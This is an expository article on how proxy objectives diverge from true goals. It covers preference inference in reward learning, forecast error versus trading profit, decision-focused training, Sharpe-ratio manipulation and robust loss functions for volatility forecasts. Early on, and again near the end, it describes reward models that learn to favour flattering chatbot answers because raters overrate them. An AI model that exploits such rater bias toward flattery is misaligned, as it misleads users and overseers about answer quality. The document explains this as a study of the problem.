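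They also argue that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is only a conjecture, since a person's real wants and biases may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. But the result about opposite wants doesn't depend on it, and that result is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify an objective.

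In practice, people do infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants. Even the weak assumption that people usually choose what they value more makes it unlikely that the investor wants to be poor.

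Reward learning relies on stronger assumptions of this kind. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of how people choose identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by it would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A common choice model says that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

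Under a logistic choice model, if 73% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, the reward of $a$ must be about 1 higher than that of $b$. This inference holds only if the model correctly describes how people choose. Suppose an honest answer is really worth 1 more than a flattering one, but flattery makes people judge the flattering answer as if it were worth 1.5 more than it is. They will then choose the flattering answer 62% of the time. A reward model that predicts this figure exactly has the best possible held-out score, but it gives the flattering answer 0.5 more reward than the honest one.

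*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to avoid such assumptions by learning the biases from data along with the rewards, using a neural network trained to imitate how a person plans. This sometimes inferred rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias, but the network planned only approximately, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases. For flattery, developers could get some of that knowledge by asking the same people to choose again after they learn which answer was right.

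## Forecast accuracy and investment value as rival yardsticks

Investors can judge forecasts on held-out data by the size of their errors or by how much money they would have made, and the two yardsticks can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose a share returns +1%, −1%, +1% and −1% over four months, and an investor buys one unit before each positive forecast and bets against the share before each negative one. An investor who follows a forecaster who predicts small moves but always gets the direction wrong loses 1% each month. Following a forecaster who always gets the direction right but exaggerates the moves earns 1% each month, even if the exaggeration is large enough to make that forecaster's errors the larger of the two.

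| Forecaster | Forecasts (%) | Average squared error | Correct signs | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 1.21 | 0 of 4 | −4% |
| Exaggerating | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 4 | 4 of 4 | +4% |
| Always zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | none | 0% |

The cautious forecaster loses money every month, even though its squared error is less than a third of the exaggerating forecaster's. The forecast of zero is useless but has the lowest squared error of the three. The exaggerating forecaster's predictions would be perfect if they were divided by three.

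*Introducing the CZAR Loss* contains a formula for less extreme cases. Suppose the return $y$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the forecast is $\rho y$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_N$. Then the probability of a correct sign is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\rho\sigma}{\sigma_N}\right),$$

which depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. The expected squared error is $(1-\rho)^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_N^2$, which also depends on scale. With $\sigma = 1$, a forecaster with $\rho = \sigma_N = 0.5$ and another with $\rho = \sigma_N = 3$ both get the direction right 75% of the time. Their squared errors are 0.5 and 13.

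### Forecast errors and profits in practice

Firms that want to maximise profit pay for professional forecasts even though, by the usual error measures, a naive model often forecasts about as well. Leitch and Tanner (1991) explained this in *Economic Forecast Evaluation* by suggesting that those measures may be poor guides to how much money a forecast makes. They compared error measures with trading profits and found only very weak relationships. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, the forecasts were of Treasury bill interest rates, and larger errors often went with higher profits. Directional accuracy, the share of rises and falls that a forecaster calls correctly, did correlate with profit. Leitch and Tanner's follow-up, *Professional economic forecasts*, used directional accuracy to judge forecasts of national output,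 and by that measure the professionals clearly beat the cheaper alternatives.

High directional accuracy does not guarantee a profit. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves 0.1% and wrong on one day when it moves 2% has 90% accuracy and a loss of 1.1%. Profit also depends on trading costs. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading in one futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date), using 1988 prices and a cost of $50 for each purchase and sale. Trading on forecasts that were right half the time lost about $6,200 in both corn and soybeans, nearly all of it in costs. With forecasts that were right 55% of the time, trading lost about $1,700 in corn but made about $6,400 in soybeans.

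They also tested how a trader's profit depends on the yardstick used to pick forecasters. Three sources predicted hog prices each quarter: an economic model, a statistical time-series model and experts at the University of Missouri. The trader followed whichever source had the best record over the previous four quarters. Over 64 quarters, the average profit was $341 a quarter when the trader judged records by squared error, and $669 when the trader judged them by profit. Subtracting a penalty for the variance of past profit gave averages between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average has a standard error of about $260, and chance could well explain the gap between $341 and $669.

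### Forty-six predictors of the stock market

Much better evidence comes from Guo and Wachter (2026), whose *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* re-examines 46 variables that published studies had proposed as predictors of the US stock market. Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov had collected these variables and found that most did poorly out of sample. Their main yardstick was the out-of-sample $R^2$,

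$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the market's return in excess of Treasury bills, $\hat r_t$ is a regression forecast that uses only earlier data, and $\bar r_t$ is the average of earlier returns. A negative value means that the investor would have forecast better by ignoring the predictor.

Even useful forecasts of returns have a tiny $R^2$. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (2026) derives the best forecast for someone who predicts the direction correctly with probability $p$, which is the same for large and small moves. If returns are normal, that forecast has an $R^2$ of $(2p-1)^2 \times 2/\pi$ relative to a forecast of zero. Being right 55% of the time therefore gives an $R^2$ of only 0.64%.

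In Guo and Wachter's data, 30 of the 46 predictors have a negative out-of-sample $R^2$, with a median of −0.25%. They then asked whether an investor could have made money from the same predictors without forecasting a number. Each month, their method subtracts the predictor's past average from its current value and takes a position in the market proportional to the difference. It reverses the position if trading this way has lost money so far. It then scales the position to a volatility of 5% a month, estimated from past data, and caps it at three times the investor's capital in either direction.

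The yardstick for these portfolios is alpha, the average return left after subtracting what their exposure to the market would have earned. Pooled over all predictors and months since 1926, alpha was 16.1 basis points a month (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), with a t-statistic of 4.57. Since 1946 it was 11.2 basis points, with a t-statistic of 4.40. Alpha was positive for 31 of the 46 predictors, but only six had t-statistics above 2, so the evidence is for the predictors as a group. Across predictors, the correlation between alpha and forecast accuracy, measured by $R^2$, is only 0.18. For example, the ratio of dividends to earnings has an $R^2$ of −0.52% and an alpha of 59 basis points a month, although most of that alpha comes from the early decades.

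### Why a useful predictor can have a negative R²

The regression has to estimate how much the market moves when the predictor changes. Guo and Wachter point out that this coefficient is the average profit of a portfolio that trades on the predictor. Investors therefore need to know roughly how much they will make to get a good $R^2$, but they only need the right direction to trade profitably. If the forecast is 3% and the market returns 1%, the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a forecast of zero. But an investor who bought because of the forecast still earned 1%. This is the exaggerating forecaster's problem again, except that estimation error causes the exaggeration.

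A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let the return be a constant plus $b$ times the predictor plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $V$ be the predictor's variance. The regression estimates two numbers from $t$ months of data, and each adds about $\sigma^2/t$ to the expected squared error. The historical average is only one estimated number, so it adds $\sigma^2/t$ once, but it misses the predictable part of returns, which has variance $b^2V$. Subtracting one error from the other and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives

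$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^2_{\text{OOS}}\big] \approx \frac{b^2 V}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{t}.$$

The first term is approximately the population $R^2$, the share of the variance that the predictor would explain if investors knew the true coefficients. With 500 months of data, $1/t$ is 0.2%, or 20 basis points, so the population $R^2$ must exceed 20 basis points for the expected out-of-sample value to be positive. With 20 years of data, it must exceed 42 basis points. Guo and Wachter estimate an average population $R^2$ of 14 basis points from the predictors' t-statistics, so the typical result with 500 months should be about −6 basis points even if the predictors are genuine.

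The penalty for alpha is much smaller. For a portfolio that trades in proportion to the regression forecast, expected alpha is lower by a fraction of about $\rho/\big((1-\rho)t\big)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between one month's predictor value and the next. Even for a very persistent predictor with $\rho = 0.98$, the loss is only about 10% after 500 months. The error in the estimated coefficient doesn't reduce the average profit because it is unrelated to next month's surprise.

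That error does make profits more volatile, especially in the early years when data are scarce, so Guo and Wachter keep the size of the bets steady instead of tying it to the forecast. In the real data, their steady-bet portfolios earned 5.0 basis points a month beyond what the market and the forecast-driven portfolios explain, while the forecast-driven portfolios earned almost nothing beyond what the steady-bet portfolios explain.

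They tested the argument on simulated histories as long as the real ones. When every predictor was genuine but weak, the median of the average $R^2$ was −0.22% and the median of the average alpha was 11 basis points. When no predictor was genuine, average alpha centred on zero and exceeded 5.6 basis points in only 5% of histories, compared with 9.7 basis points in the real data. With five times as much data, genuine predictors would have had a positive $R^2$ on average, so $R^2$ is valid in principle but weak at detecting small effects in a century of returns.

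### Beating the market or adding to it

Goyal and colleagues also looked at investment returns and still concluded that the predictors were of little use. They tested whether a portfolio that trades on a predictor earns a higher average return than holding shares, whereas Guo and Wachter test whether adding such a portfolio to a holding of shares improves the investor's total position.

The market rises in most months, so a strategy that bets against it as often as on it will usually fail the first test. Suppose the market earns 0.58% a month above Treasury bills, and a timing strategy with no average exposure to the market earns 0.16%. The strategy earns less than the market on its own, but an investor who holds both earns 0.74%. The combination is also riskier, so Guo and Wachter computed a risk-adjusted return, the average return minus a penalty for variance. For an investor with moderate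 risk aversion, adding an equal mix of all the timing portfolios (adjusted to remove their long-run market exposure) raised the risk-adjusted return from 0.25% to 0.37% a month.

Alpha is the better test for somebody who already owns shares, but these alphas leave out trading costs, and the strategy sometimes borrows heavily. The researchers who proposed the predictors also chose them for their past success, so Guo and Wachter split each history into three parts. Average alpha was 31.5 basis points a month before the original study's sample, 20.1 during it and 0.7 afterwards. The alpha before the sample suggests that the predictors weren't just products of a search through the data. But the alpha afterwards was so small that an investor should probably not trade on them now. Guo and Wachter think that trading by other investors eliminated the profits.

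### Training on the decision

If accuracy and investment value can disagree, a natural remedy is to train the model on the value of the decisions it leads to. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for evaluating forecasts this way and notes that weather forecasters already do so. Decision-focused learning extends the idea from evaluation to training. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) gave it its best-known form in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. For an investor, their loss takes four steps to compute:

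1. The model forecasts the returns $\hat r$ of all available assets.
2. An optimiser chooses the portfolio $w^*(\hat r)$ that would be best if the forecasts were exact.
3. The actual returns $r$ arrive, and the portfolio earns $r^\top w^*(\hat r)$.
4. The loss is the shortfall from the best possible portfolio, $r^\top w^*(r) - r^\top w^*(\hat r)$.

Suppose an investor must put everything into one of two shares. The model forecasts returns of 5% and 4%, but the shares return 1% and 3%. The investor buys the first share and earns 1% instead of 3%, a loss of 2 percentage points. Forecasts of 10% and 30% would have been much less accurate, but the loss would have been zero because the investor would have bought the second share.

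In Elmachtoub and Grigas's example, a driver chooses between two roads whose costs depend nonlinearly on one observed variable, but the driver's model can only use straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road over a range of conditions. Fitting the lines to the decision loss instead makes every decision on the training data correct, because the lines cross in the right place even though they fit the data poorly.

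This loss is hard to train on. A small change in the forecasts usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere, as the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains, and training gets no signal about which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with an upper bound called SPO+, which is convex. When the second of two shares turns out to be the better one, SPO+ reduces to

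$$\max\big(0,\; (r_2 - r_1) - 2(\hat r_2 - \hat r_1)\big).$$

For the forecasts of 5% and 4%, the SPO+ loss is 4. SPO+ is twice the margin loss used for ranking pairs of stocks, with the margin set to half the actual gap, so the loss is zero when the forecast gap is in the right direction and larger than that margin. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that when the distribution is fully known, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss under mild conditions, including that outcomes are symmetric around their mean.

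The effect on a model is easiest to see when the optimiser also penalises risk. Suppose the investor maximises expected return minus $\lambda$ times variance and can hold any amount of each asset. The decision loss then works out as

$$\frac{1}{4\lambda}\,(\hat r - r)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat r - r),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the assets' variances and covariances. This is squared error with different weights. If the assets are uncorrelated, an error of one percentage point counts 16 times as much for an asset with 5% volatility as for one with 20%, because the investor will hold far more of the safer asset. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes earlier research that found the same tilt. It biased the return forecasts in ways that improved portfolios despite larger prediction errors.

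If the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, ordinary squared error typically does better than decision training, according to *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024), which cites a proof that in that case regret shrinks faster with squared error as data accumulate. Decision training mainly helps when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, as with the straight lines for the two roads. Most models of returns are too simple in this sense, but their data are also very noisy, and the decision loss ignores much of the information in those data.

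### Results with real portfolios

One encouraging result comes from a problem that requires no return forecasts. *Estimating Covariance for Global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (2025) trains estimators of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to produce the portfolio with the lowest volatility, and reports that they consistently lead to better decisions than estimators trained on squared error. This case may be unusually favourable because variances are more stable and easier to estimate than average returns.

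Results for return forecasts are less clear. Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, tested several methods on US exchange-traded funds from 2016 to 2024, with monthly trading and a fee of 0.5% of the amount traded. They also tried training directly on the Sharpe ratio. For this, a small neural network converts forecasts into portfolio weights that are positive and add up to one. Because the weights change smoothly with the network's parameters, training can maximise

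$$\frac{r^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

without a separate optimiser, and without requiring the forecasts inside the network to be accurate.

| Training method | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPO+ | 14.1% | 19.1% | 0.79 |
| Squared error, then optimiser | 9.0% | 14.8% | 0.66 |
| Network trained on return | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.36 |
| Network trained on Sharpe ratio | 1.3% | 13.0% | 0.17 |

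The network trained on the Sharpe ratio had the lowest Sharpe ratio of all nine strategies in the study. This isn't strong evidence against the objective, because the network had more parameters than the linear models and only about a year of data for each monthly retraining, so it could easily have fitted noise. Wang and Hasuike suggest unstable training as one cause.

SPO+'s lead over squared error is also uncertain. Over nine years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, and the two methods differ by 0.13. The ranking depends on the period and the details. A version of SPO+ that allowed for trading fees did much better than squared error in 2020 (2.17 against 0.80) and much worse in 2024 (0.75 against 1.70).

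Wang and Hasuike's second paper of 2026, *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, is more critical. Models trained with SPO+ produced forecasts far larger than any realistic monthly return, as one might expect from a loss that doesn't penalise exaggerated gaps. Monthly portfolio turnover was 84% to 96%. Even if each dollar of turnover incurred the 0.5% fee only once, turnover of 95% a month would cost almost 6% a year. Increasing the optimiser's aversion to risk barely helped, perhaps because inflated forecasts outweigh the penalty for risk.

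The table shows Sharpe ratios from 2020 to 2026 at the lowest risk aversion they tested.

| Method | Dow Jones shares | Eight broad funds | Ten sector and style funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPO+ | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| SPO+ with gradual trading | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Squared error, then optimiser | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| Historical averages, then optimiser | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Untreated SPO+ did worse in all three markets than an optimiser that used historical average returns and no forecasting model. The results were more mixed at higher risk aversion. Gradual trading, which moves the portfolio only a tenth of the way towards the new target each month, cut turnover to about 9% and made SPO+ competitive. But it also spreads the money across choices made in many different months, so diversification may explain part of the improvement.

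### How profit measures mislead

The Sharpe ratio is closer to what investors want than squared error is, but it is still a proxy. It omits trading costs, for example, unless the analyst subtracts them first. A strategy that earns 1% a month above Treasury bills with 4% monthly volatility has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.87. Subtracting trading costs of 0.475% a month lowers the ratio to 0.45.

Large gains can also lower the Sharpe ratio, which is a less obvious flaw. Suppose a fund earns an excess return of either 0% or 2% each month with equal probability. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is 1. If the fund then receives a free lottery ticket that adds 10 percentage points to its return one month in ten, the mean doubles to 2%, but the standard deviation rises to 3.2%. The Sharpe ratio falls to 0.63, and the manager could raise it back to 1 by discarding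 the ticket.

A fund that owns shares can sell call options on them, giving up any gains above the strike price in return for a fee now. It can also sell put options, which insure the buyer against large falls. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that a manager with no information about future prices can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio with trades like these. The portfolio that maximises the ratio gives up very large gains and accepts larger losses in bad markets. Managers can manipulate alpha in similar ways.

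A short record also makes selling insurance look better than it is. Suppose a fund gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 49.5% in the other, so its expected profit is zero. It has a 55% chance of going five years without the large loss. If the fund's other holdings add 1% of monthly volatility and no expected profit, a typical record without the loss has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, although the true value is zero. A model trained on the Sharpe ratio over those five years would learn to sell insurance.

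Other measures fix only part of the problem. *Quantifying the Risk–Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes several and applies them to forecasts by treating a reduction in forecast error as a return. The Sortino ratio divides return by the volatility of negative returns only, so the lottery ticket no longer counts against the fund. The Omega ratio compares total gains with total losses. Maximum drawdown is the worst fall from a peak. But none of them reflects the insurance seller's large loss before it happens.

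Managers can also manipulate a measure over time. After a lucky start, a manager can protect a high Sharpe ratio by taking less risk for the rest of the period, and after an unlucky start, by taking more. Goetzmann and colleagues therefore look for a measure that an uninformed manager can't expect to improve by departing from the benchmark. They derive four requirements:

- The score must rise with every return, so that throwing away gains never helps.
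- It must be concave, meaning that each extra gain adds less than the one before, so that borrowing more or adding pointless risk doesn't help.
- It must add up separately over time, so that past luck doesn't change which risks are worth taking now.
- It must use a power function of returns, which makes it consistent with how a market in equilibrium prices risk.

With monthly data, these requirements lead to

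$$\Theta = \frac{12}{1-\gamma}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+r_t}{1+f_t}\right)^{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of months, $r_t$ is now the fund's total return, $f_t$ is the return on Treasury bills and $\gamma$ is a degree of risk aversion. The result is the certain annual return above Treasury bills that would be as good as the fund's actual record. The analyst sets $\gamma$ so that holding the benchmark is the best choice for somebody with no information, which for the US stock market gives a value of roughly 2 to 4.

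With $\gamma = 3$ and a Treasury bill return of zero, the lottery ticket raises the first fund's score from 11.8% to 22.2% a year. The insurance seller, without the other holdings, scores −11.5% a year if large losses occur as often as expected, but +6.0% over five years without one. The protection against manipulation holds on average over possible histories, so a fund can still look good in the history that happened. An investor who wants to rule out hidden insurance selling has to examine what the fund holds and how those holdings would do in a crash.

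## When a noisy stand-in still ranks forecasts correctly

A proxy can be very inaccurate on any given day and still rank forecasts correctly on average. For example, banks and funds forecast the variance of a share's daily return (the square of its volatility) to judge how much they could lose. Nobody ever observes this variance, so analysts score the forecasts against a proxy.

One such proxy is the day's squared return, which is unbiased but very noisy. Another is realised variance, the sum of the squared returns over short intervals within the day. If a share gains 1% in the morning and loses 1% in the afternoon, its squared return for the day is almost zero, but its realised variance from the two half-days is 2 (with returns in percent).

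Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, calls a loss function robust if replacing the true variance with a conditionally unbiased proxy never changes which of two forecasts has the lower expected loss. A proxy is conditionally unbiased if its expected value, given everything known before the day begins, is the true variance. Squared error is robust in this sense, even though outliers affect it strongly.

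### The squared-error case

Let $\sigma^2$ be the true variance, $h$ the forecast and $\hat\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + e$ the proxy. Then

$$(\hat\sigma^2 - h)^2 = (\sigma^2 - h)^2 + 2(\sigma^2 - h)\,e + e^2.$$

Given the information available before the day, $\sigma^2$ and $h$ are fixed, so the expected value of the middle term is zero if the proxy is conditionally unbiased. As with unpredictable errors in a model's labels, the noise then adds the same amount to every forecast's expected loss, leaving the differences between forecasts unchanged.

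Suppose a share's daily returns are normal with mean zero and a volatility of 2%, so their variance is 4. One forecaster predicts a variance of 5 and another predicts 2. Their squared errors against the true variance are 1 and 4. The squared return, used as a proxy for the true variance, has a variance of $2\sigma^4 = 32$, so their expected squared errors against it are 33 and 36. The gap is still 3, but the errors against the proxy are a poor measure of how accurate either forecast is.

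The proxy's errors need to average zero in calm and turbulent markets separately, not just over all days. If the proxy is too high in calm markets and too low in turbulent ones, the errors may cancel overall, but a forecaster who reproduces that pattern will score better than one who reports the true variance.

### QLIKE and the other robust losses

Hansen and Lunde (2006) showed in *Consistent ranking of volatility models* that a loss ranks forecasts correctly if its second derivative with respect to the variance does not depend on the forecast. The difference between two forecasts' losses is then linear in the proxy, so its average depends only on the proxy's average and unbiased noise has no effect on it. Patton derived a necessary and sufficient condition under some regularity assumptions. The robust losses are those consistent for the mean, which all follow Gneiting's formula with a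 convex function $\phi$, apart from terms that don't involve the forecast.

Besides squared error, the best-known example is QLIKE, which comes from the likelihood of a normally distributed return:

$$L(\hat\sigma^2, h) = \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{h} - \log\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{h} - 1.$$

QLIKE penalises low forecasts more than high ones. If the true variance is 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same squared error, but their QLIKE losses are 0.31 and 0.07. QLIKE also depends only on the ratio of variance to forecast. Multiplying both by 10 leaves QLIKE unchanged but raises squared error a hundredfold. Volatile periods therefore dominate a comparison based on squared error.

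Both losses belong to a family that Patton obtained by also requiring that a change of units, such as from percentages to decimals, can't affect the ranking. Up to a constant factor, its members have $\phi''(x) = x^b$ for some number $b$. Setting $b = 0$ gives half the squared error, and $b = -2$ gives QLIKE. For small errors, the loss is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\sigma^2)^b\,(\sigma^2 - h)^2,$$

so a lower $b$ gives less weight to errors on volatile days.

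Two robust losses can rank the same forecasts differently. If the true variance is 1, squared error ranks a forecast of 0.5 above one of 1.6 (losses of 0.25 and 0.36), while QLIKE ranks 1.6 above 0.5 (0.10 and 0.31). Patton's theorem guarantees only that each loss gives the same ranking with the proxy as it would with the true variance, so the designer still has to decide which kind of error is worse.

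### How absolute error selects the wrong forecast

Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, and for normal returns the median of the squared return is only 0.455 times the true variance, as in Gneiting's simulation. With a true variance of 1, a perfect forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.97 against the squared return, compared with 0.86 for a forecast of 0.455. Absolute error therefore ranks the perfect forecast below one that is less than half the true variance, and more data would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

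Researchers had often chosen absolute error, logarithms or proportional errors because they worried that a few extreme days would decide a comparison based on squared error. Patton calculated which forecast scores best under each of these losses when the proxy is the squared return. The table gives the results for normally distributed returns.

| Loss function | Best-scoring forecast, as a multiple of the true variance |
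| --- | --- |
| Squared error | 1 |
| QLIKE | 1 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | 0.64 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 2.37 |
| Squared error divided by the squared forecast | 3 |

The distortions are often larger when returns have heavier tails, meaning that extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution. With a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the multiple for standard deviations falls from 0.64 to 0.56, and the last multiple in the table rises from 3 to 6. Patton thinks these distortions explain why many studies found that the best volatility model changed with the loss function.

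The other losses can still suit other goals. Patton points out that a trader may care about the profit from an option strategy, in which case the most useful forecast may not be the true variance. The problem arises when analysts say they want the variance but use a loss that favors a different forecast.

A more accurate proxy reduces the distortion. If volatility is constant during the day and the analyst computes realised variance from 13 half-hourly returns, the forecast with the lowest absolute error is about 0.95 times the true variance. With 78 five-minute returns, it is 0.99 times. In *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models*, Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2009) found in simulations that losses without the guarantee can still rank models correctly if the proxy is accurate enough. The more similar the models' forecasts are, the more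 accurate the proxy has to be. When they used such a loss to compare 16 models of three exchange rates, inferior models moved up the ranking as the proxy got worse.

### Preserving the order or the size of a difference

Patton's definition requires only that the proxy preserve the order of two forecasts. In principle, a loss could meet this requirement while the proxy shrinks a large difference in expected loss to almost nothing, which would make the better forecast very hard to identify. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) therefore defines a stricter property, exact robustness, which requires the expected difference in losses to be the same with the proxy as with the true target. The paper calls Patton's weaker property ordering robustness.

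The loss functions that preserve the ranking of forecasts under a noisy proxy are provably the same ones that preserve the size of the differences in expected loss. Intuitively, if noise could change the size of those differences, it could also reverse some of the small ones. The proof doesn't assume that the forecasts are of a mean, but it shows that they have to be. No loss function can therefore robustly rank forecasts of a median using a conditionally unbiased proxy.

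Changing the condition on the proxy doesn't help either. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that exact robustness for medians and other quantiles requires the proxy and the target to have the same distribution, which in effect rules out measurement error. This is a surprising reversal, since the median is known for being more robust than the mean in ordinary estimation. The result also casts doubt on published comparisons that used absolute error to rank forecasts of inflation and economic growth, since official statistics measure both with error.

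### Better proxies need fewer days

A robust loss gives the right ranking in expectation, but an analyst has only a limited number of days. For squared error, the difference between the losses of forecasts $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$h_1^2 - h_2^2 - 2(h_1 - h_2)\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

so given the forecasts, its variance is $4(h_1 - h_2)^2$ times the variance of the proxy. In the example with forecasts of 5 and 2, the average difference is 3 and its standard deviation with squared returns is 34. If every day were like this one, the expected difference would reach two standard errors only after 512 days, or about two years of trading. Realised variance from 13 half-hourly returns has a thirteenth of the variance, so about 40 days would be enough.

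Holzmann and Klar, in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove more generally that a less variable unbiased proxy makes loss differences less variable, which gives tests more power to tell forecasts apart. They illustrate this with simulated returns from a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and today's squared return. One forecaster uses this model, and another uses ARCH(1), a simpler model that ignores today's variance. The Diebold–Mariano statistic divides the average difference in losses by its standard error, and a value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

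| Loss and proxy | Statistic in favour of the correct model |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error, squared returns | 0.79 |
| Squared error, realised variance from five-minute returns | 3.98 |
| QLIKE, realised variance from five-minute returns | 5.59 |

Each forecaster's 1,000 forecasts are the same in every row. Scoring them against squared returns couldn't distinguish the two forecasters, but scoring them against realised variance did so easily. These numbers come from a single simulated history, but averages over 500 histories showed a similar pattern.

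The advantage of QLIKE has less theoretical support, as Holzmann and Klar know of no theorem that explains it. It also didn't appear in all of their real data. When they compared volatility models for three cryptocurrencies over 1,261 days, QLIKE separated the models better than squared error did for Bitcoin and Ethereum, but worse for Ripple. For Bitcoin, switching from squared returns to a proxy based on hourly returns made little difference under squared error but a considerable difference under QLIKE.

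Hoga and Dimitriadis found the same benefit from better proxies in forecasts of US economic growth. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, because the forecasters know more. The evidence for this was stronger when the proxy for true growth combined spending and income data than when it used spending data alone.

### Heavy tails and short samples

On a single day, the worse forecast may well score better. When the true variance is 4, the forecast of 2 beats the forecast of 5 whenever the squared return is below 3.5, which happens on 65% of days. The forecast of 5 wins on average only because it does much better on the remaining days, when returns are large. A few large returns can therefore determine the ranking, and a short sample may contain too few or too many of them.

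Heavy tails make this worse. The variance of a squared return is $(\kappa - 1)\sigma^4$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. For normal returns, $\kappa$ is 3. If $\kappa$ is 6, the analyst in the example needs 1,280 days instead of 512. If $\kappa$ is infinite, the squared return has no finite variance, so the usual standard errors for squared-error comparisons are invalid. Heavy tails also affect realised variance. When Holzmann and Klar replaced normal returns with skewed, heavy-tailed ones, their tests lost more power with realised variance than with squared returns, because the returns within the day were far more extreme than the daily totals.

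In *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, Wang, An and Zhu (2021) argue that choosing a robust loss is not enough, because Patton's result concerns long-run expectations. They propose limiting the influence of extreme returns on the proxy. The simplest version caps each squared return. This reduces noise but makes the proxy too low on average, whereas Patton's result requires an unbiased proxy. To keep the bias small, they raise the cap in proportion to the square root of the sample size.

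Their preferred version estimates the variance from several days' returns using a Huber loss, which squares small deviations but grows only linearly for large ones. In tests on Bitcoin, which once fell by more than 20% in a day, this proxy and an ordinary weighted average of squared returns led to similar conclusions in long samples, but the Huber proxy gave more stable comparisons in short ones.

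### What the theorem requires

If the proxy's expected error is $c$ instead of zero, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + c$. For example, realised variance computed only from trading hours leaves out overnight price moves. If those moves account for a fifth of the full day's variance, the best-scoring forecast will be 20% too low, no matter how many days of data the analyst uses.

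The proxy's own data can't establish that it is unbiased, because they show the proxy's average under given conditions but not whether the true variance equals that average. Volatility is an unusually favourable case because variance is by definition the expected squared deviation from the mean, so the squared return is unbiased apart from the square of the mean return, which is tiny for daily data. An analyst can then check whether realised variance is unbiased by testing whether its difference from the squared return is predictable. Economic growth has no equivalent benchmark, so Hoga and Dimitriadis have to assume that nobody can predict the errors in the official figures in advance.

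The theorem also applies only to ranking a given set of forecasts that don't affect the proxy. A fund that trades heavily on its own volatility forecasts might move the prices used to compute realised variance, which would make the error $e$ depend on the forecast $h$.

Errors in the ratings of a chatbot's answers similarly depend on the answers themselves, because people tend to rate flattering ones too highly. Collecting more ratings averages out random differences between raters, but not this bias.

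## Checking a proxy against outcomes that arrive late

When the true outcome arrives late, designers can test a proxy on past cases, as medical researchers have long done. A trial may need many years to show whether a drug extends lives, so researchers often judge the drug by a surrogate, an outcome they can measure sooner or more cheaply, such as tumour size. A surrogate is useful only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on survival.

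### Surrogates in medicine

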